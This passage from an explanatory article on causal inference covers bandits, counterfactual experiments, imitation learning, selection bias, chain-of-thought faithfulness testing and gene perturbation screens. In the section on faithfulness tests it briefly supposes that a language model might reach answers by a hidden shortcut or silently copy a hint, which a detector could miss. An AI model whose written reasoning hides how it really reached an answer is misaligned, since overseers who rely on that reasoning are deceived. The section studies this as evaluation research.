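2. Pick a machine for him at random.
3. Record the result under both the machine he wanted and the machine he played.

Among gamblers who wanted machine 1, chance alone now decides who plays which machine, so the comparison between the machines is fair. The state's inspectors did nearly all of this, but they didn't record which machine each gambler wanted.

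### How well the method plays

A player who wants to win money will not keep picking machines at random. One standard method, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible win rates for each machine. In every round the player draws one rate at random from each range, plays the machine with the highest draw, and updates that machine's range with the result. Bareinboim and colleagues adapted this by keeping a separate range for each combination of intended and actual machine. Their version also starts with the visitor's records, which already show what happens to gamblers who follow their first choice, and early on it favours whichever option is ahead.

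They simulated 1,000 rounds of play, repeated the simulation 1,000 times, and compared each method with an ideal player who knows the gambler's situation in every round. Standard Thompson sampling fell short of that player by an average of 150.47 wins. Picking machines at random would fall short by 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 wins per round, or 150 in all, so the standard method did no better than chance. A version that took the intended machine into account, but used neither the records nor the early lean, fell short by 11.03 wins, and the full version by 0.94. Most of the improvement therefore came from taking the intended machine into account.

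In a second set of simulations, machine 1 has the higher win rate in the records, 40% against 15%, but machine 2 does slightly better in a randomised trial, 37.5% against 35%. Yet gamblers who want machine 1 would raise their chance of winning from 40% to 60% by switching, and those who want machine 2 would raise theirs from 15% to 30%. Standard Thompson sampling fell short by 83.56 wins, compared with 4.71 for the full version.

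Players can also use the inspectors' results. In the four-machine casino, Forney and colleagues combined the records, the trial and the player's own experience. They used equations like the one above to fill gaps in one source with data from the others. Over 3,000 rounds, the shortfall was 42 wins, compared with 65 for the method that used only the records and the player's experience.

A player who takes her intentions into account can always choose to ignore them, so her best strategy is at least as good as the best one without them. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) prove this in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, and show that the two strategies are equally good when no hidden factor affects both the choice and the outcome. They apply the result to automating a shop's ordering. A system that takes the manager's intended order as an input, and sometimes overrules it, can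 do better than one that replaces her altogether, because her intended order may be a response to something the system cannot observe.

### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

The casino example shows that it is possible to collect data on some counterfactuals. This was commonly thought impossible, because a person who has done one thing can't go back and do the other. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, work out which other counterfactuals allow it. They assume that an individual can go through each causal process only once. A patient who takes a drug and then an antidote is no longer the same patient, since she may, for example, have built up a tolerance.

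Their criterion starts from a list of every variable that the question involves, directly or through its causes, with the conditions under which each would have to occur. An experiment can sample the answer, at least in principle, if and only if no variable appears under two different conditions. The casino question passes because it needs the gambler's natural choice and his result on the assigned machine, each only once. Suppose instead that a gambler wanted machine 1, played it and lost, and the question is whether he would have won on machine 2. This question fails because it requires his result on both machines in the same round. The first section's question, whether a drug would have saved a patient who went without it and died, fails for the same reason.

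The criterion also depends on the causal graph. Suppose a drug affects the liver and the kidneys only through its level in the blood. No experiment can show how one patient's liver responds to a high dose while her kidneys respond to a low one, because the blood level would have to be high and low at the same time. The experiment would be possible if the drug reached the two organs by separate routes and a researcher could control each one.

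Such separate control is often feasible when studying software. In one of Raghavan and Bareinboim's examples, auditors suspect that an automated speed camera penalises certain colours of car. Colour might also affect speed, if other drivers react differently to a red car. Lending people cars of random colours would measure both effects together. The auditors instead recolour the cars in the video, so that the software receives footage of a red car travelling at the speed its driver chose in a blue one.

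In another example, a college uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another for scholarships. The college wants to be sure that a candidate who passes the admission screen but is refused a scholarship would also have been refused one if she were of another race. If only the name reveals race, the college can test this by sending the same application to both models with a different name on each copy. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated 1,000 pairs of models trained with a penalty based on ordinary randomised tests, in which both copies carry the same name. Nearly half of the pairs still discriminated by more than five percentage points on the measure the college cared about. Models trained with the two-name test almost always met the requirement.

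The same freedom can improve decisions. Park and Lee (2026), in *Counterfactual Structural Causal Bandits*, consider a hospital where a doctor hears a patient describe her symptoms in her own words, while an AI tool receives a standardised version that may differ. They treat each combination of what the doctor hears and what the tool receives as another option for a bandit player to try. In a small invented system where one variable affects the outcome by two routes, the best single setting succeeds about 24% of the time, but sending a different value down each route succeeds more than 80% of the time. The number of options grows quickly, so much of their paper is about which ones a player can safely leave out.

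### Calculating what nobody can sample

If a learner knows the graph but assumes nothing about the form of the equations, it can calculate a quantity exactly from observations and experiments only if some experiment could, in principle, sample that quantity directly, as Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) prove in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*. Cheryl could work out the effect of bananas from other data, without an experiment, but the learner can't do the same for a counterfactual that fails the criterion. It needs stronger assumptions, or has to settle for a range.

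Counterfactual data can narrow the range. The gambler in the earlier example wanted machine 1, played it and lost. From the visitor's records alone, the chance that he would have won on machine 2 could be anything from 0 to 100%. Counterfactual data show that gamblers who want machine 1 win 45% of the time on machine 2. Of every 100 such gamblers, 15 win on machine 1, 85 lose on it, and 45 would win on machine 2. At most 15 of those 45 would also win on machine 1, so between 30 and 45 of the 85 losers would have won on machine 2. His chance is therefore between 35% and 53%. The casino's full payout table would not narrow this range further, because win rates alone don't determine how often the same gambler would win on both machines.

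A range can be enough to make a decision. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulate an addiction programme that assigns counselling to some participants. How much a participant benefits from counselling depends on which of the first section's four response types they belong to, which nobody can observe. Records and an ordinary trial put the average benefit of counselling everyone between −1.3 and 1.6, which doesn't settle whether counselling is worthwhile. Randomising separately within groups puts the benefit between 5.7 and 11.6 for people who would not normally have been assigned counselling, and between −2.5 and −0.1 for people who would. The programme should therefore counsel only the people it would not normally have assigned to counselling.

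### When nobody knows the intention

All of this depends on knowing what people were about to do, which most data sets don't record. Hospital records show which drug a doctor prescribed. Trial records show which drug was randomly assigned, but rarely what the doctor would have prescribed to the same patient. Raghavan and Bareinboim acknowledge that their kind of randomisation will not always be feasible.

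Asking people what they intend to do may also change what they intend. A gambler who has to name a machine may think again, and a doctor who knows that someone is recording her first instinct may become more careful. Their stated intentions would then reveal less about the hidden factors than their unprompted choices would have. Forney and colleagues answer a related worry, that people often don't know why they choose as they do. Their method needs only the choice itself, so a gambler doesn't have to be aware of the blinking lights, but this doesn't help if the question alters the choice.

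There are some partial remedies. An experimenter may be able to infer the intention from something people do anyway, such as reaching for a machine. If the agent is a computer program, she can log the action it selects before it acts. With two options, she can use the equation above instead of asking anyone, as long as the records and the trial cover the same kind of people. She can also check for signs that the question has had an effect. Gamblers randomly assigned to the machine they named should win as often as gamblers whom nobody has questioned, which in this casino is 15% of the time. A clear difference would suggest that asking has had an effect, but the absence of one would not prove that the answers are sound.

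### Learning from another agent's choices

A learner may have only a log of what someone else observed and did. Imitation learning trains a program on such logs. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains the program to predict an expert's actions from what the expert could observe. The program can predict these actions very well even when it misidentifies their causes.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Drivers who are braking at one moment are usually still braking the next, so the light is an excellent predictor of braking. A program trained on video that includes the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on, and on the road it will then fail to brake for a pedestrian. If the trainers cover up the dashboard, the program has to rely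 on the pedestrian and drives well. The previous moment is a confounder here, since it affects both the light and the driver's next action. The mistake is invisible in the log because the expert was driving throughout. It comes out only when the program takes over and its own actions decide whether the light is on.

The symptom is that extra information makes the program perform worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game in which some programs received the car's recent path as well as the current image. These programs were better at predicting the expert's actions on new data, but they drove an average of only 145 units, compared with 269 for programs without the path, and had 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4. They produced the same effect in five simpler tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In the video game Pong, for instance, they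 printed the action as a small number on the screen, and the program became better at predicting the expert but worse at playing.

Their remedy is to intervene. Any subset of the inputs might be the true causes of the expert's actions, so they train one network that can act on any subset, by hiding a different random selection of inputs each time. They then search for the right subset in one of two ways:

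- **Acting.** The program plays whole episodes using different subsets, and gradually favours the inputs that go with high scores. It needs a total score for each episode but no further help from the expert.
- **Questioning the expert.** The program finds situations in which the subsets lead to the most disagreement about what to do, and asks the expert what she would do there. In the car, a revealing case would be an empty road with the brake light on.

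On two simple control tasks, both methods identified the true causes. Acting took only tens of episodes, and questioning needed far fewer answers than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the situations that the program gets into. To reach similar scores, DAgger needed hundreds of answers on one task and tens of thousands on the other. On three Atari games, acting brought a large improvement but questioning did not help. De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for the score. They tested the remedy only in fairly simple, artificial settings, and it works best when each input represents a single feature of the scene. In one test, scrambling the inputs so that causes and irrelevant features were mixed made the results worse.

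Some later methods need outside knowledge instead of interventions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with programs that repeat the expert's previous action. Because the designers know in advance which variable is misleading, they can train the program from recorded data alone. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look while performing the task, which indicate what matters to them.

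Other researchers change the scene. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works until somebody moves one of them. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), trainers vary the starting state, which they can usually choose, and use the results to decide which inputs to hide from the program. This method requires no questions to the expert and no causal graph, but it was tested on only two simple simulated tasks.

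Causal confusion also affects programs that learn what people want instead of copying what they do. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study that used people's choices between pairs of robot movements to train a model of the goal in three robot tasks. The model relied on features that merely accompanied the preferred movements, even when it had many comparisons to learn from.

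## Trials on people who were already selected

Trials usually assign treatments at random but rarely recruit participants at random. A drug trial enrols patients who already have the disease, and a company can test a new app feature only on people who already use the app. This kind of selection can make unrelated variables look related in hospital records, as the first section described. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2025) show in *When Selection Meets Intervention* that it can also lead researchers to infer a false causal graph from a properly randomised trial.

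### Glucose and hearing

The first example is an invented trial of a drug that lowers blood glucose. In the general population, glucose and hearing ability are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value from 1 to 2. In the example, high values of either contribute to Alzheimer's disease, and the trial enrols only Alzheimer's patients, whose two values add up to 3 or more. Someone with a glucose level of 1.25 can enrol only if their hearing is at least 1.75, while someone with a level of 1.75 needs only 1.25. Among the enrolled patients, better hearing is therefore associated with lower glucose, with a correlation of −0.5.

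The doctor randomly gives patients either a placebo or the drug, which lowers glucose by 0.5. Average hearing is 1.67 in both groups, and she correctly concludes that the drug does not affect hearing. But the relationship between glucose and hearing differs between the groups. Placebo patients with a glucose level of 1.25 have hearing between 1.75 and 2, with an average of 1.875. Treated patients with a level of 1.25 had a level of 1.75 before treatment, so their hearing is between 1.25 and 2, with an average of 1.625.

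Programs that infer causal graphs from experiments look for this sort of difference. If you intervene on a cause, its effect changes, but the way the effect depends on the cause stays the same. If you intervene on an effect, the cause doesn't change, but a given value of the effect now goes with different values of the cause. The glucose trial fits the second pattern, so a standard program will draw an arrow from hearing to glucose, which could lead the doctor to try treating high blood sugar with hearing aids.

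Randomising the other variable too would expose the mistake, as it would with a hidden common cause, because improving patients' hearing would not change their glucose. But selection and a hidden common cause predict the same results in both trials, so she still couldn't be sure that selection was responsible. Passive data may not distinguish them either. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2025) gives two models of four observed variables, one with a hidden variable and one with selection, that imply identical constraints on the ranks of the covariances (roughly, on how many separate sources the associations could have).

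### Selection before and after treatment

Luo, Dong and colleagues show that adding the selection to the causal graph does not fix the problem. Many programs already represent an intervention as an extra variable with an arrow to its target, so one could add another variable for enrolment, with arrows from glucose and hearing, and specify that everyone in the data has enrolled. But the resulting graph implies that the drug will change the distribution of hearing and leave the relationship between hearing and glucose unchanged, which is the reverse of what happens in the trial.

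The graph puts events in the wrong order. It describes people who receive treatment before selection, as in a social programme for newborns that researchers evaluate years later. Suppose the doctor gave her drug to a random half of the general population and then applied the enrolment rule. Treated people would have glucose levels between 0.5 and 1.5, so they would need hearing of at least 1.5 to reach a total of 3. Average hearing among those who enrolled would be 1.83 for the treated and 1.67 for the untreated, so the drug would appear to improve hearing. At a glucose level of 1.25, hearing would lie between 1.75 and 2 in both groups.

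A trial of the glucose drug would therefore give these results, depending on why glucose and hearing are related:

| Reason for the relationship | Hearing overall | Hearing at a given glucose level |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose affects hearing | Changes | Stays the same |
| Hearing affects glucose | Stays the same | Changes |
| Hidden common cause | Stays the same | Changes |
| Selection before treatment | Stays the same | Changes |
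| Selection after treatment | Changes | Stays the same |

Selection after treatment is also common. *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of clinical trials that analyse only participants who attended more than 80% of their scheduled visits. Laboratories do something similar when they discard unhealthy cells after a gene experiment. This kind of selection mimics a causal effect, often in both directions. If the doctor changed hearing instead of glucose, glucose would appear to respond. Two variables can't affect each other in a system without feedback, so apparent effects in both directions point to selection.

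Hou, Park and Li (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables*, prove that when there may be hidden causes as well as selection after treatment, intervening on each of the N observed variables, one at a time, is sufficient and in the worst case necessary. That is one more experiment than Eberhardt and colleagues need without these complications, but the learner learns less. The experiments yield a summary graph that shows which observed variables remain related whatever else the learner adjusts for, and something about their order, but does not identify the hidden causes or the selection rule. The procedure needs at most 2.5 × N² statistical tests, or 1,000 for 20 variables, whereas the number can grow exponentially with older methods.

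### Shrubs, birds and pests

A wrong graph can fit the data from the glucose trial, but no graph of the usual kind can fit the data in Luo, Dong and colleagues' second example, even with an extra variable for selection. An ecologist studies fields where shrubs attract birds and birds eat pests. Shrubs have no direct effect on pests, and in her first survey, shrubs and pests are unrelated among fields with the same number of birds. She then plants more shrubs. Birds increase and pests decrease, as she expected, but among fields with the same number of birds, those with more shrubs now have fewer pests. She wonders whether she has planted a new kind of shrub that repels pests directly.

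The shrubs are ordinary. The false effect arises because she chose fields that had a pest problem. In the simulated version, the equations are:

- Shrubs = E₁
- Birds = s(shrubs + E₂)
- Pests = s(−2 × birds + E₃)

Here, s is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the E's are background factors between −1 and 1. The study includes only fields where pests exceed 0.4. Planting raises the shrub score by 4 on average, but the increase varies between fields.

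Suppose two fields both have a bird score of 0.95 after the planting, but field A started at 0.3 and field B at 0.6. Field A had few birds, so it could have a pest problem without much else encouraging pests, and any E₃ above about 0.19 was enough to get it into the study. Field B had pests despite having more birds, which required an E₃ above about 0.79. Perhaps pests particularly like its crop. Planting shrubs doesn't change the crop, so field B still has the higher E₃, and its expected pest score is now 0.27, compared with 0.22 in field A. Field A's birds caught up because it gained more shrubs, 3.8 units against 2.5. An ecologist who compares the two fields will therefore see equal numbers of birds, but fewer pests in the field where she planted more shrubs.

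This comparison was harmless before the planting because E₃ had to exceed the same threshold in any two fields with the same number of birds, and their shrubs gave no further information about pests.

### One graph for two worlds

To represent all this, a graph has to include the state of each field or patient at the time of selection. Luo, Dong and colleagues do this with what they call an interventional twin graph. It contains:

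- the variables as researchers measure them, after any intervention;
- a second, unobserved copy of every variable that the intervention affects, holding the value from before it;
- the background factors of those variables, with arrows to both copies;
- the selection variables, which depend on the values from before the intervention;
- an indicator of whether the intervention took place, with an arrow to its target.

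The shared background factors carry what is particular to a patient or a field from one world into the other, as they do in the first section's three-step calculation of a counterfactual. No one has to measure the same individual twice, which helps biologists because measuring a cell's gene activity usually destroys the cell.

For the glucose trial, the graph has a path from the treatment indicator to new glucose, back through glucose's background factor to old glucose, and on through enrolment to hearing. Enrolment and new glucose are both colliders on this path. Enrolment lets the association through because everyone in the data has enrolled, but new glucose blocks it unless someone compares patients with the same new glucose level. The graph therefore implies that treatment is unrelated to hearing overall but related to it at a given new glucose level, as the doctor found.

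The graph copies only the affected variables because the others keep the values they had before the intervention. In the pest example, if the ecologist had sprayed the pests instead of planting shrubs, the number of birds would not have changed. Comparing fields with equal numbers of birds would then also have meant comparing fields that had equal numbers when she chose them, so no false effect would have appeared. A graph with two copies of every variable would not show this.

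Interventions normally leave existing independences intact or add new ones, but after selection they can create associations that were absent from the passive data. Selection also makes it harder to work out what an unknown intervention acted on. The ecologist changed only the shrubs, but the relationships between shrubs and birds and between birds and pests both change in her data. A colleague who didn't know what she had done could think that she had intervened on all three.

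### What the method recovers

Luo, Dong and colleagues built an algorithm called CDIS on the twin graph. It first learns what it can from the passive data, then compares that data with the data from each intervention, and finally uses the rules of the twin graph to work out the direction of more links. It doesn't need to know the targets of the interventions, but it assumes no hidden common causes.

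With unlimited data, every arrow in its output is a true direct effect, and the variable at the head of the arrow has no influence on selection, either directly or through its effects. A link without arrowheads means that both variables influence selection, but leaves open whether either affects the other. All three of the ecologist's variables influence which fields she studies, so a correct output for her data contains no arrows. She knows from the experiment that planting shrubs brought in birds, but the output graph cannot show this.

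The choice of interventions also matters. In the glucose example, intervening on glucose alone cannot distinguish selection from an effect of hearing on glucose, but intervening on both variables can. The ecologist's first survey could also be explained if birds don't eat pests and she picked fields for their birds as well as their pests. Interventions on shrubs or birds would rule this out, provided the analyst knows the target, but interventions on pests would not. Luo, Dong and colleagues have not proved that CDIS finds everything the data could reveal, but they searched about 50,000 combinations of graphs and targets, with up to 15 variables, and found no case where it fell short.

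The tests of CDIS used simulated systems of 5 to 20 variables, with 5,000 samples remaining after selection and 20 simulations for each setting. In most settings, more than 70% of the arrows CDIS drew were correct on average. For the existing methods, the figure was generally below 65%, although one of them sometimes did better. The gain is fairly modest, given that the simulations generated data exactly as the twin graph assumes. The simulations also based selection only on variables in the earlier half of the causal order, because otherwise there would have been few arrows to find.

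The tests on real data are harder to judge because nobody knows the true graphs. One data set covers 24 regulatory genes in lung cancer cells that researchers had exposed to one of four drugs or to a control substance. CDIS drew an arrow from the gene RELA to RUNX1, but the evidence Luo, Dong and colleagues cite concerns a related gene, RUNX3. Another arrow, from JUNB to MAFF, has support from a study in which JunB increased the activity of Maf family genes. CDIS also linked STAT3 to ETS2 and RUNX1 in a way that could come from studying only one type of cell.

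The second data set comes from a randomised trial with first-year college students. In CDIS's graphs, a programme of advice and study groups improved only women's results, while the chance to win a scholarship affected only men's. Luo, Dong and colleagues interpret this as a real difference between the sexes rather than a product of selection, but they have no independent check on it.

### Correcting the estimates

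Selection can be a problem even for a researcher who already knows the graph. A randomised trial gives the right average effect for the people in it, but people outside it may respond differently. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, warn that randomisation cannot remove selection bias and that researchers can rarely detect it from the data.

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, work out when a correction is possible. Their main example is a survey about a training programme, in which people who earn more are more likely to report their earnings. Suppose 75% of the trainees who reply got a pay rise. The true rate could be 75%, if all trainees are equally likely to reply, or 50%, if those who got a rise are three times as likely to reply. A researcher can't tell which is right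 by collecting more replies. Without outside data or further assumptions, a researcher can recover how the outcome depends on the treatment if and only if selection is independent of the outcome given the treatment.

Outside data can help if some set of background variables Z accounts for the link between selection and the outcome. The researcher adjusts for Z as Cheryl did for potassium, but takes the outcome rates from the selected sample and the weights from the whole population. If Z is age, for example, the weights can come from a census. For passive data, Z also has to remove confounding, and a set that corrects for one problem may not correct for the other. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) gives an example in which three sets of variables would each remove the confounding, but only one also allows a correction for selection.

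For a new drug there may be no passive data of any use, only a trial on unrepresentative patients. He, Wang and Li (2025), in *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic*, adapt the method to this case. Like Luo, Dong and colleagues, they draw two linked copies of the graph, one for the world where selection took place and one for the world of the experiment. If selection is unrelated to the experimental outcome in the combined graph, the trial needs no correction. This would be so if recruitment depended only on which drug patients used to take, and if their old drug had nothing to do with how ill they were. Otherwise the researcher needs a Z that separates the two, and the formula is

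P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | do(X = x), Z = z, selected) · P(Z = z)

He and colleagues simulate a pneumonia trial in which severely ill patients have a 70% chance of being enrolled and mildly ill patients a 30% chance. In the population, half of all cases are severe.

| | Standard drug: recovery | New drug: recovery | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate in the population | 60.0% | 81.3% | 21.3 points |
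| Trial, uncorrected | 52.9% | 76.9% | 24.0 points |
| Trial, corrected for severity | 61.3% | 81.6% | 20.3 points |

The new drug helps severely ill patients more, so a trial with too many of them exaggerates its advantage. The correction removes most of the error in each recovery rate, and the rest is sampling error. In a second simulation, with a continuous outcome, increasing the sample from 100 to 4,000 patients cut the error of the corrected estimate by about two thirds but did not change the error of the uncorrected one.

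The correction requires that the researchers recorded severity in the trial, that they know how common severe cases are in the population, and that nothing else that affects recovery influenced who enrolled. A real trial may not meet these conditions. The doctor in the glucose trial could not use the correction to learn how well the general population hears, because hearing was one of the criteria for enrolment, so she would have to measure people's hearing.

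### Counting only the right answers

Researchers who study language models can introduce the same bias when they choose which answers to analyse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether the answer depends on that reasoning, researchers often change one step and check whether the answer changes to match. Some run this test only on questions that the model originally answered correctly. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) measures how much difference this restriction makes.

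They used arithmetic problems made up of several linked steps. The model solved each problem once in its original form and once, separately, with one intermediate value replaced, and a program calculated the right answer to both versions. Pan and Pan counted the model as following the change if it got the altered problem right. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, gave these results on 1,000 problems:

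| Original problem | Followed the change | Did not | Share that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 299 | 216 | 58.1% |
| Answered incorrectly | 208 | 277 | 42.9% |
| All | 507 | 493 | 50.7% |

Keeping only the correctly answered problems therefore raises the score by 7.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 10.4). In general, the distortion equals the covariance between following the change and answering correctly, divided by the share of correct answers. It disappears if the model answers every problem correctly, because no problems are then excluded.

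Three other models had distortions of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though only the largest was statistically significant on its own. Even small distortions can change a ranking. DeepSeek-v4-pro had the highest score of the four models across all problems, but only the third highest on the problems it had answered correctly. The top three scores were so close that this change in rank could easily be due to chance.

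The distortion arises partly because the filter favours easy problems. GLM-5.3 solved 75% of problems with one step that could be changed and followed the change in 92% of them, but for problems with eight such steps the figures were 36% and 41%. Differences in the number of steps account for about 43% of the distortion, and Pan and Pan leave the rest unexplained. Some of the rest may come from how they measure reliance. They count a model as not following the change if it makes an arithmetic mistake on the altered problem, even if it used the new value, and a model prone to mistakes on one version of a problem is likely to make them on the other.

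Selection could also produce collider bias if a model sometimes reached the right answer by a shortcut that bypassed its written reasoning. Pan and Pan planted possible shortcuts in the problems and detected no use of them in the main tests, but their detector would miss a model that silently copied a correct hint. They recommend scoring every problem whenever a program can calculate the right answer to the altered version. Programs can do this easily for arithmetic but seldom for questions in ordinary language, for which Pan and Pan have not measured the distortion.

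## Gene perturbation screens: which genes, in which cells

Biologists can now intervene on thousands of genes in a single experiment. A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, and the products of some genes raise or lower the activity of others. Biologists call a causal graph of these influences a gene regulatory network. Drug developers want these networks because they would show what else is likely to change when a drug blocks a gene.

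One of the main experimental methods is Perturb-seq, which works as follows:

1. Choose the genes, and make one or more guides for each. A guide is a short piece of RNA that matches part of the gene's DNA. Add some control guides that match nothing.
2. Use a virus to deliver the guides to a large pool of cells, often so that each cell receives guides for only one gene. The guide leads a protein to the gene, and depending on the protein's design, it cuts the gene, blocks it or boosts it.
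3. Wait several days for the effects to appear.
4. Separate the cells into droplets, and count the RNA copies of each gene in each cell. The guide shows up in the same reading and identifies the cell's perturbation.
5. Compare the cells that carry a given guide with the control cells, and infer a network from the differences.

Disabling a gene by cutting it is close to do(X = 0). Blocking or boosting it is a soft intervention, because its usual regulators still have some influence.

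*Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq* (Replogle, Saunders and colleagues, 2022) was the first study to do this for nearly every active gene in a type of human cell. The researchers blocked 9,866 genes in K562, a line of leukaemia cells. They also ran smaller screens in K562 and in RPE1, a line of non-cancerous retinal cells, mostly on genes that cells need to grow. About 31% of the perturbations in the large screen clearly changed the cells' overall gene activity, compared with 2% of the control guides.

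### What the experimenters fix in advance

Before a screen starts, researchers must choose which genes to perturb, in which cells, how strongly, and when to measure the result. Each choice can hide some of the genes' effects.

If a screen doesn't perturb a gene, it can show how that gene responds to other genes but not what it does to them, and the gene may be a confounder of the genes that are perturbed. A perturbed gene can also seem to do nothing because the perturbation was too weak. Replogle and colleagues typically reduced a target's activity by 85.5% in K562 cells, so a gene that works well enough at 15% of its normal level would look unimportant. About 7.5% of their perturbations also reduced the activity of a neighbouring gene, whose effects an analyst could mistake for the target's.

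The readings came six to eight days after the virus delivered the guides. By then a brief early response may be over, and the direct effects of perturbing a gene have had time to cause further effects. The measurement destroys the cell, so researchers cannot follow these changes in a single cell.

The choice of cell line seems to matter more than a two-day difference in timing. Replogle and colleagues measured how similar the perturbations' effects were to one another within each screen, then compared those patterns across screens. The correlation was 0.82 between the K562 screens at day six and day eight, but only 0.37 between K562 and RPE1. The RPE1 screen also used a slightly different blocking protein, which may explain a little of the gap. In RPE1, cells with abnormal chromosomes tended to stop dividing. Of these cells, 68% were in a resting or early phase of the cell cycle, compared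 with 44% of cells with stable chromosomes. The shift was smaller in K562, which lacks p53, a protein that can halt the division of damaged cells. Someone who studied only K562 could have concluded that abnormal chromosomes do little to slow cell division. An earlier study of signalling proteins, *Context Specificity in Causal Signaling Networks Revealed by Phosphoprotein Profiling* (2017), also found that the effects of inhibitors depend on the biological background.

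### Cells that die before the reading

A screen measures only the cells still alive at the end, an example of the selection after treatment described in the previous section. Suppose two genes, A and B, are each active in half of all cells, independently of each other, and a cell survives if at least one is active. Among the unperturbed survivors, B is active in two thirds. If an experimenter switches off A, every cell without an active B dies, so B is active in all the survivors. This makes it look as though A had been suppressing B, and switching off B would likewise make B appear to suppress A.

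*Gene Regulatory Network Inference in the Presence of Selection Bias* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a pair of genes in leukaemia cells that fits this pattern. Perturbing AURKA changed the activity of TOR1AIP1, and perturbing TOR1AIP1 changed the activity of AURKA, although databases list no regulation between them. Effects in both directions point to selection if there is no feedback. The method assumes no feedback, but feedback is common among genes, so its conclusion about any one pair is uncertain.

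Luo and colleagues used growth rates as a check. If two genes jointly determine which cells survive, perturbing either one should change how fast the cells multiply. In three screening datasets, 75% to 80% of the pairs the method flagged passed this test. But a gene can affect growth for other reasons, so some of those pairs may still be mistakes.

Essential genes cause a further problem, because the cells that survive their perturbation may be those in which it failed. Cutting a gene sometimes leaves a working version, and cells with a working version outgrow the rest, so the screen underestimates what the gene does. Replogle and colleagues blocked genes instead of cutting them, partly because blocking acts more evenly across cells. They also added extra copies of the guides that slowed growth most. This leaves more cells to measure at the end, but those cells may still be the ones in which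 the perturbation failed.

### CausalBench

In theory, data from interventions should help a program choose between graphs that fit passive data equally well. In *CausalBench*, Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022) tested whether this happens with real cells. They used data from Replogle and colleagues on 622 perturbed genes in K562 and 383 in RPE1, with more than 160,000 cells from each line. They kept only perturbations that changed the activity of at least 50 genes, appeared in at least 25 cells and, where measured, cut the target gene's activity by at least 30%. This filter removed failed perturbations, but also genes that regulate only a few others.

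Nobody knows the true network, so Chevalley and colleagues scored the inferred ones on cells they had held back:

- **Mean Wasserstein distance.** For each arrow from A to B, this measures how far B's activity shifts when A is perturbed, and then averages over all the arrows. Higher is better.
- **False omission rate.** This takes pairs with no path from A to B in the inferred network, and counts how often perturbing A changed B all the same. Lower is better, although even a perfect network would score about 5% because of chance results.

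A network with only the few strongest effects does well on the first score and badly on the second. Neither score distinguishes a direct effect from one that passes through other genes.

Programs that used the perturbed cells did no better than those that ignored them. For example, GIES extends an older program, GES, by adding data from interventions, but it did not outperform GES in either cell line. GRNBoost ranked first in the combined ranking for K562. It looks for genes whose activity predicts that of other genes and does not use the perturbations.

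The perturbations may still have held useful information. Most of the programs could not handle hundreds of genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues split the genes into groups and ran the programs on each group. Every gene outside a group then became a possible hidden cause of the genes inside it. Many of the programs also assumed that there was no feedback.

### The contest that followed

A machine learning contest the next year invited people to make better use of the perturbations. Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues (2023), in *The CausalBench challenge*, report that several entries improved as the share of perturbed genes grew. One of the best, Mean Difference, is very simple. For each perturbed gene, it subtracts every other gene's average activity in control cells from its average in the perturbed cells, and it draws arrows for the largest differences. SparseRC instead fits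 a model of the whole network, on the assumption that only a few genes start the changes seen in any one cell. These are some of the results for K562:

| Method | Mean distance, 25% of perturbations | Mean distance, all perturbations | False omissions, 25% of perturbations | False omissions, all perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Difference (1,000 arrows) | 0.401 | 0.590 | 17.7% | 17.0% |
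| SparseRC | 0.291 | 0.357 | 16.4% | 16.5% |
| GIES | 0.153 | 0.155 | 17.9% | 18.3% |

Mean Difference looks for almost the same thing that the distance score measures, so its result shows that the large shifts recur in new cells, but not that the arrows are direct. If A strongly affects B and B strongly affects C, the method will probably draw an arrow from A to C as well. It also cannot draw an arrow from a gene that nobody perturbed. SparseRC can, which may be why it lost only 18% of its distance score when three quarters of the perturbations were missing, while Mean Difference lost 32%.

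Another way to deal with missing perturbations is to predict their results. In *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025), adding predicted results to the data before inferring a network lowered the false omission rate. However, the added results are only as reliable as the model, which may well mispredict the effects of perturbing a gene with an unusual role.

### Six methods on melanoma cells

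In *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, Sprengel and Velten (2026) tested six methods on real cells and on simulated genes, where the true network is known. With ten simulated genes and no measurement noise, the methods that used interventions all did better than the one that didn't. Scores ranged from 0 to 1 and rewarded correct arrows and, to a lesser extent, complete networks. Two causal methods, AVICI and DCDI, scored 0.92 and 0.90, Mean Difference 0.80, GIES 0.76 and a newer version of GRNBoost 0.53.

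The causal methods lost their advantage under more realistic conditions. With 40 genes, a few of which regulated many others, GIES fell to 0.30. When Sprengel and Velten added the noise that comes from counting RNA in single cells, AVICI and DCDI got much worse, and Mean Difference did best on the 40 genes.

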